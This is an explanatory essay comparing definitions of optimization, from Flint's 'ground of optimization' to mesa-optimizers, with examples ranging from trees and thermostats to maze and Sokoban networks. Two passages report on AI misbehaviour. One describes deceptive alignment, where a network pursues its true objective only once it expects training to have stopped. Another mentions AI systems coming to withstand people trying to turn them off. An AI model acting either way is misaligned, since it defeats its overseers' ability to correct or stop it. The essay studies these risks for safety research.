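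In *The ground of optimization*, Flint imagines a sealed region 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil, suitable air and one tree. Almost all possible arrangements of the region's atoms are a uniform haze. The basin of attraction is the set of arrangements that contain a viable tree, including a seed in the ground, and the target set is those in which the tree has reached its maximum size. If someone moves the soil, strips some leaves or cuts off a branch, the tree may end up a different shape but will still grow to full size. Flint adds that the tree will sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base. This is true of oaks and willows but not of most pines, so the size of the basin depends on the species.

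Flint can't find a part of the tree that does the optimizing. Natural selection doesn't drive this tree's growth inside the sealed region, though it may explain why the tree exists. DNA looks like a better candidate, because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can be fatal. But every cell has its own copy, and a strand of DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and energy that the rest of the tree collects.

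For the same reason, Flint considers a tree harder to retarget than a robot. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once. That is true of a grown tree, but every tree begins as a single fertilized cell, and a change to that cell's DNA passes to all the cells descended from it. How easily a system can be retargeted can therefore depend on when someone intervenes.

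In a review of Demski's post, Adam Shimi proposed replacing selection and control with internal and external optimization. Internal optimization is search, and external optimization is Flint's notion of a system that reliably moves towards a target. Shimi thought every internal optimizer is also an external one, but not the reverse, so the tree would be only an external optimizer. This division is cleaner than Demski's because it separates a system's internal process from its results. Another reader objected that a search takes place within a model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the search may optimize nothing outside it. Shimi replied that the program's own variables still move reliably towards a minimum, at least if the search converges. That saves the claim by drawing the system's boundary around the computer, but then an external optimizer need not affect the outside world.

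### Is Flint's definition too broad?

Flint's definition also counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, but a weak one, because a barrier on the slope is enough to stop the ball. The system counts as a stronger one if it includes a robot that lifts the ball over the barrier.

A house works the same way. If it is 5 °C outside, an unheated house will drift to 5 °C from any indoor temperature, which makes it a weak optimizing system with 5 °C as its target. If the outside temperature drops to −3 °C, the house will drift to −3 °C instead. A house with a thermostat and a good heater returns to 20 °C at either outside temperature. If the heater can keep the house at most 25 degrees warmer than the outside air, the house can't stay at 20 °C when it is colder than −5 °C outside.

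However, a system that is more robust to some disturbances can be less robust to others. Flint points out that flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, and changing a sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. A plain ball has no such weaknesses. To say that the valley with the robot is more robust overall, we have to decide which disturbances matter.

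The barrier also tests Vanessa Kosoy's objection that the clause about perturbations is redundant. Flint gives both valleys the same target and the same basin, which is every starting place for the ball. If the target and basin alone determined how well a system optimizes, the two systems would be equally good at it, but the barrier stops only the plain ball. Kosoy could reply that barriers belong in the configuration space. The robot's basin would then include valleys with barriers, the plain ball's basin mostly wouldn't, and the clause would be redundant again. This is logically correct, but it requires the analyst to foresee everything that might get in the ball's way. The clause adds something whenever the description covers only part of what could happen, as Flint's description of the valley does.

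Kosoy's review also says that the definition is just that of an attractor, a standard notion in the mathematics of systems that change over time. Flint had said as much, but didn't know whether the mathematics covers systems that settle in some respects and not in others. Kosoy answered that it does, as a matter of routine. The essay's value then has to come from how it applies the notion, and one application is simply inconsistent. Flint first denies that a satellite is an optimizing system, because a satellite that someone nudges stays in its new orbit. Later he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into, whose states would all be in the target set. The first answer is the right one, since a limit cycle draws in nearby paths and an ordinary orbit doesn't. (A satellite low enough to feel the air does have an attractor, but it is the ground.)

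In a comment on Flint's essay, Ngo used an example from Ramana Kumar to ask whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy turns the galaxy into a system optimizing for a really big black hole. Flint accepted that it does. His answer may be too hasty, because a star can circle a black hole for billions of years without falling in. But for gas that loses energy and spirals inwards, the black hole is like the bottom of the valley, and Flint's answer is consistent.

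Taken literally, the definition has the opposite problem, which is that no system meets it. Flint asks for physically closed systems, and one commenter objected that no closed system moves from a larger set of states to a smaller one, because entropy doesn't decrease. Classical mechanics supports this objection, since by Liouville's theorem a set of states of an isolated system keeps the same volume as it evolves, if one counts the position and momentum of every particle. The ball seems to break this rule only because we ignore the heat that friction leaves in the ground. To apply Flint's definition, the analyst has to count coarse features, such as where the ball is, or let heat escape. Flint does suggest supplying power from outside or setting a time limit, but his reason is that everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays.

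Kosoy's most important criticism is that the definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent combines optimization with learning, so it can steer many possible universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we talk only about the risks of optimization, we have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures. Those problems need very different solutions from the risks of AI. Flint never claimed that all optimizing systems are agents, and he says that the tree isn't one. But Kosoy is right that Flint doesn't explain what distinguishes agents from other optimizing systems. A missile can follow an aircraft whose turns nobody predicted, which already makes it somewhat more like an agent than the ball is, though it may learn nothing.

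### Targets and rankings

Ngo also objected to the phrase "evolve towards". Either the system must reach the target set, or one needs some way to tell whether it is getting closer. Once all the configurations are ranked, it is unclear why there should also be a line between targets and everything else. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target state, because at any speed they will try to go faster. Flint gives a similar case in his essay, noting that a person's bank balance has no upper limit. Ngo suggested keeping Flint's perturbations and using a utility function, which gives each configuration a number for how good it is.

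Rohin Shah reached a similar view in a discussion of AI systems that settle for a good enough result. Shah said that describing them would require a continuous notion of goodness instead of a target set. The other participant wanted to be able to call something a dog-maximizer even if it reliably ended up one dog short of the maximum. That system fails completely if the target set contains only the maximum, but its result is just below the top in a ranking of outcomes.

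This change brings Flint much closer to Yudkowsky, whose formula starts from a ranking. Alex Altair worked out a combination in a draft. From Flint it takes a system whose states follow one another by fixed rules, and from Yudkowsky a ranking of states and a probability for each. The ranking needn't be anyone's preference, so no mind has to be involved. Altair scores each state with Yudkowsky's formula and measures a system's progress by the difference. If pₓ is the probability of being in a state at least as good as x, a system that goes from x to y has gained

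log₂(pₓ/p_y) bits.

Suppose half of the valley is at least as low as the ball's starting point, and the ball rolls into the lowest sixty-fourth. The ball goes from 1 bit of optimization to 6, a gain of 5 bits. A satellite that returns to the same state after one orbit gains no bits, however the states are ranked, provided the probabilities stay fixed. This agrees with Flint's first answer about satellites.

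The formula describes only one path, though. If someone ranks the final resting place of some billiard balls highest, the balls gain many bits by getting there. Finding out that this was luck requires nudging a ball to see what happens, and Altair left a measure of robustness for later. The probabilities also depend on what the observer knows. Altair imagines space probes that land on a cloudy planet and roll to the bottoms of craters, which surprises only people who didn't know about the craters. *Defining optimization*, the Dovetail group's wiki page, looks for ways to calculate an optimizing system's strength, robustness and target, but has no formula that combines them. It also says that no definition is generally accepted.

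Ngo has since moved away from utility functions. *On Goal-Models* points out that a rocket locked on to a target only checks whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks the goals of intelligent agents may be similar. An architect, for example, may have an ideal cathedral in mind without being able to score all the others. This is closer to Flint's target set than to the utility function Ngo recommended in 2020. Rankings are better for comparing outcomes, but describing a thermostat or a missile with one may attribute to it preferences that appear nowhere in its workings.

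### How the accounts classify the three

Flint counts the tree, with its soil and air, as an optimizing system. A heated house and a missile chasing an aircraft also meet his definition, within limits, though he doesn't analyse a thermostat or a missile himself. Demski treats all three as examples of control and thinks a measure of control could rate them above the bottle cap.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer excludes the tree, a missile that steers by formula, and an ordinary thermostat, even though the thermostat represents its target. It would include a missile that searched through possible courses.

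Yudkowsky's formula can score all three once someone chooses a ranking and a baseline. His proviso about simpler descriptions probably excludes the thermostat, since "it turns on the heater when the room is cold" covers everything it does. The missile and the tree fit this proviso better, because an observer can often predict the hit or the full-grown tree without being able to predict each turn or branch. Filan doesn't classify any of the three in his post. He later called a liver an optimizer, partly because it keeps conditions in the body stable, which suggests that he might accept the thermostat and the tree too.

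## A one-step solver and a trained neural network

Flint's definition concerns where a system ends up, which suits trees, thermostats and missiles because they all act over time. But the mathematical problem of finding the x that minimizes f(x) doesn't mention time. A commenter under *The ground of optimization* called this the biggest objection to Flint's definition and gave the example of a program that finds the answer without making any guesses.

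### Solving for the minimum in one step

The program takes a convex function, meaning one shaped like a bowl, differentiates it and solves algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. For (x − 3)² + 1, the slope is 2x − 6, which is zero only at x = 3, so the program prints 3. Unlike the square-root program, it has no estimate to improve, and it can't recover from interference. If someone pauses it after it has differentiated the function and changes the stored −6 to −8, it solves 2x − 8 = 0 and prints 4, with no later step to correct the error.

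Flint found the case fascinating, but asked why needing time should count against a definition. The commenter replied that time isn't part of the original problem, so it would be surprising if optimization turned out to require it. The commenter also described a system that tests many options in parallel and picks the best. With the same function, it might calculate the values at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (10, 5, 2, 1, 2 and 5) and output 3. This is a clear case of search, yet if someone changes the stored 1 to a 7 before the comparison, the system outputs 2 or 4, so it is no more robust than the algebraic solver.

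Another reader wanted separate names for the two ideas. A "maximizer" finds the best value by any means, while an "optimizer" improves from a starting point. Under these definitions, the one-step solver is only a maximizer, and gradient descent that gets stuck in a poor local minimum is only an optimizer. The distinction is clear, but most people use the words interchangeably.

The argument continued under Demski's post, where someone pointed out that running any program takes the physical computer through a series of states, and asked why the computer's initial state shouldn't count as the starting configuration. The critic answered that Flint requires the target set to be a smaller part of the starting set, but the computer's possible states before it runs the solver and after it finishes may not overlap.

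There is a way around that reply. Let the target be every state in which the output cell holds 3. Until the program writes its answer, a 64-bit cell can hold any of 2⁶⁴ values, and all of them lead to a 3. This gives a large basin and a small target, but a program that multiplies 6 by 7 passes the same test, with 42 as its target. Flint can include the solver this way only by including every program that reliably gives an answer. It seems better to leave the solver out and accept that his definition doesn't cover everything mathematicians call optimization. (Putting the solver in a loop would bring it back in. If it starts afresh from the stored function every second, a wrong −8 lasts at most a second.)

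The solver also poses a problem for the definition given by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires both an explicit objective and a search through possible outputs. The solver has an objective, the stored formula, but never tries a value of x. If the algebra counts as searching all the numbers at once and ruling out every one except 3, then a calculator's arithmetic also counts as a search.

Other programs have the opposite problem. Each time a computer runs the instruction

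y ← y(1.5 − xy²/2),

y usually moves closer to 1/√x. With x = 2 and a first guess of 0.7, the next values are 0.707 and 0.70710676, which is off by only about 0.00000002. If someone overwrites y with 1, it recovers within a few rounds, so Flint's definition includes it. But the objective appears nowhere in the instruction. The critic who raised this example proposed a looser requirement, that a person should be able to work out the objective fairly easily by inspecting the mechanism, without having to run it and see where it ends up. That is a sensible repair for one line of code. Whether it helps with a neural network depends on how much anyone can learn by inspecting one.

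### Objectives that nobody wrote

Programmers choose a score for a neural network to achieve. A training procedure, usually a form of gradient descent, then finds the network's algorithm by adjusting its internal numbers until the network scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and the score the base objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from "mesa", which they give as Greek for "below". The criterion its search uses to choose among options is the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

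They also define a behavioural objective, the goal a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. A bottle cap's behavioural objective is just the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap. They expect a mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective to be more informative, because its search keeps pushing its behaviour in one direction.

In their example, programmers reward a network for reaching doors in mazes, and all the doors in training happen to be red. The network might learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and both rules produce the same behavior in training. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, a network that learned to go to red things will skilfully find its way to a red object. They call such a network pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

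"Risks from Learned Optimization" compares this to evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes. Evolution produced human brains, which the paper treats as mesa-optimizers, but humans sometimes decide not to have children.

### Hubinger's case for looking inside

In February 2021 Hubinger defended this approach in an interview with Filan on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI risk research. Hubinger mentioned Flint's essay as another way to define optimization, along with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. He didn't think behavioural definitions were necessarily wrong, but he thought they didn't help to predict how likely training is to produce an optimizer.

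Suppose programmers train a network on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and reward it for reaching the exit. They then put it in larger mazes, with the arrow somewhere in the middle. One network trained this way might go to the exit and another to the arrow, even though both behaved identically in training and earned the same reward. The reward therefore can't explain why training would produce one and not the other. Hubinger's explanation is inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to favour some networks over others that score equally well. A bias towards simple networks, for example, depends on their internal structure, so to predict its effects, one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is. Hubinger expects training to favour search, because search is relatively simple and works in many situations.

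Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and that people couldn't say much about the insides of networks, so it might be easier to start from the known fact that training favours networks that behave as if they were optimizing the score. Hubinger agreed that training mostly selects on behaviour, but he considered this a problem and had been looking for ways to train networks on their internal properties as well. Behaviour in training still can't distinguish the two maze networks. When Filan asked why programmers can't just train the network on the situations it will be used in, Hubinger answered that the world keeps changing, if only because the date advances. Even if training never stops, the network has to respond to each new situation before anyone can correct it.

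Hubinger's argument counts against judging a network only by its behaviour in training. Flint's definition doesn't do this, because a basin of attraction includes what would happen if someone moved the arrow. In Flint's terms, the two networks are parts of different optimizing systems even while they behave the same, since one system's target is "at the exit" and the other's is "at the arrow". To discover the difference, somebody has to think of moving the arrow, which is easy in a maze. It is much harder to think of an equivalent test for a network trained on a large part of the internet.

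Moving the arrow may not be enough to reveal the network's objective, either. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a case they call deceptive alignment, in which a network's objective is to reach the arrow, but it can predict that training will change this objective if it goes there. It therefore goes to the exit for as long as it expects training to continue. A test would reveal its objective only if the network didn't mistake the test for training.

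Looking inside would avoid this problem if people knew what to look for, but Hubinger and colleagues are less sure about that in the paper than the interview suggests. Their ultimate worry, according to a footnote, is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

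Critics have objected to both parts of the definition, the explicit objective and the search. The human brain presumably has no part that encodes an explicit objective function for the rest to maximize, so humans might not qualify, although they are the paper's own example of mesa-optimizers. A network can also pursue the wrong goal without any search. In a game where an agent opens chests with keys and earns a reward for each chest, a small network might learn the rule "go to the nearest key", which works well while keys are scarce. Where keys are plentiful, it goes on collecting keys it can't use, just as an agent that searched for ways to maximize keys would. Rohin Shah strongly agreed with these criticisms and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense. The second objection is stronger, because the paper could drop humans as an example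 and lose little, but a definition meant to identify dangerous networks should include one that reliably pursues the wrong goal.

### Adding a network to its environment

Flint gives a face-recognition network as an example of an AI system that isn't an optimizing system. The network is feed-forward, so it passes a picture through its layers once and outputs an answer. If someone overwrites the values in a middle layer, the later layers carry the error forward, much as the one-step solver does. Hubinger and colleagues also generally exclude image classifiers, but their reason is that these classifiers don't search.

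A similar network that steers a car can be part of an optimizing system. The network has no feedback loop of its own, but driving creates one because the car's movement changes the next camera image. If a gust of wind pushes the car sideways, the next image shows the car out of place, and the network steers it back.

In a comment under *The ground of optimization*, Shah turned this idea into a definition. An object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment makes that environment an optimizing system for the task's target. The object performs better if the system reaches the target faster or withstands more perturbations. It is more general if it can solve more tasks and more varied ones. In these terms, the usual worry about AI is that as AI systems become more general and more robust, the perturbations they withstand may come to include people trying to turn them off.

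Shah noted that this definition is too broad. It counts an accounting program as solving a task, because a person using the program reliably ends up with correct accounts. Shah suggested also requiring the system to withstand changes in what the person does. Flint noted separately that a robot that can put a vase anywhere needs a destination in its memory, and that with a different destination it is strictly a different object. Flint proposed thinking of a general agent as a rule that takes a goal and produces an object for it.

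Shah considered it an advantage that "search" and "mesa-objective" become less important in this framework. Only where the network and its surroundings end up matters, not whether the network contains a stored objective. Another commenter tested this with the example of a huge trained model and a small interface that passes it tasks. Together they might do almost anything a person can, though neither would be an optimizing AI alone. Shah was happy to count the combination as one, and explained that he usually used "mesa-optimization" to mean that running the trained model produces some sort of reasoning, not that the model fits the paper's definition.

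The disadvantage is that the framework can't express what a system is trying to do. Shah gave the example of locking puppies in cages, which Shah could do but wouldn't. Anyone who looked only at Shah's behaviour would conclude that Shah couldn't. Flint tried to describe an AI with good intentions as one that would achieve the person's goal in a wide range of harmless environments, though perhaps not after unlikely mistakes or in unusual conditions. But he conceded that this missed the point of the AI researcher Paul Christiano's concept, which Flint took to involve looking inside the AI and understanding its goals. Shah agreed. This limitation is serious for safety, because an AI that never does harm may be unable to, may not be trying to, or may not have had the chance.

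### Does reaching a goal require search?

If every system that robustly reaches its target had to search internally, Flint's definition and the search-based one would apply to much the same systems. Whether such systems must search is a narrower version of what Alex Altair calls the agent structure problem, the question of when behaving like an agent implies being built like one.

A table listing the right move for every situation would work in principle but would be too big to use. A maze on a 10 × 10 grid has 180 places for an inner wall, which allows 2¹⁸⁰ layouts, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴. A network that solves mazes it has never seen must therefore be using something more compact than such a table.

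An optimizing system need not use search. In a maze of corridors whose walls all connect to the outer wall, anyone who keeps their left hand on the wall will eventually reach an exit in the outer wall. The method works from any square and in mazes of any size, and it still works if someone moves the walker elsewhere in the maze. By Flint's definition, a robot using it would form an optimizing system with its maze, without comparing routes or storing a map. If the maze has a detached block of wall, the robot may circle that block for ever.

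A robot that could pursue many different goals would need more than this. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which others can recover from its choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and the agent must choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes. Either the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than" when k is small and "at most" when k is large. It switches at about 70, which reveals how often it expects the door to open. The result doesn't apply to the wall follower, because it has only one goal. The proof supports Hubinger's view that capable behaviour constrains what is inside a network, but a good policy could contain a predictive model without using it to search through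 and compare plans.

Researchers have found better evidence of search in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. Simple rules like wall following work poorly, and looking ahead helps. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. They trained simple classifiers to read from the network's internal activity, for each square, which way the player would move and push the boxes. When they altered this activity to encode a different plan, the network's moves changed accordingly. The network also did better when it had extra time to compute before moving, and this ability emerged during training along with the plans.

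*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. The network's memory contains several grids laid out like the warehouse. High activity at a square in one of them means a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. At each step of the computation, the network extends paths of high activity forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another path take over.

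The network is close to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, since it builds candidate routes and discards bad ones before it moves. It is less clear that it scores the routes on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The marked squares help start the paths, but that is different from scoring each finished plan. For Flint, the network and the puzzle form an optimizing system if they reach a solution from many positions, whatever happens inside the network. However, many positions are outside the basin of attraction because boxes are stuck.

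Whether a large language model counts as a searcher can depend on whether one examines a single pass through the network or the whole loop that generates the text. A single pass produces only the next piece of text, and looks more like the face recognizer than like search. But the program running the model feeds its output back in, and a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning often considers several approaches before settling on one, so some of the search takes place in the text.

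### How the accounts classify the solver and the network

Flint's definition excludes the one-step solver, unless one defines the target so broadly that every calculator qualifies. On a plain reading, Hubinger and colleagues' definition also excludes it, because it tries no candidates. It isn't selection in Demski's sense for the same reason, and it isn't control because it doesn't steer anything. Yudkowsky's formula scores its answer at about 12.6 bits if the possible answers are the 6,001 numbers from 0 to 6 in steps of 0.001. His proviso lets us call this optimization if the solver can handle many functions and "it prints the lowest point" describes it more simply than the algebra does. Filan's post doesn't settle whether the solver is an optimizer.

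Flint excludes the face recognizer but includes a trained network together with its maze or road if the whole system reliably recovers from disturbances. A Sokoban network nearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the face recognizer and a network that merely goes to the nearest key do not meet it. Demski would class a network moving through a maze as control, with selection inside it if it compares routes before it moves. Yudkowsky's formula gives the exit-seeker and the arrow-seeker the same score in every training maze. Filan does not classify these networks in his post.
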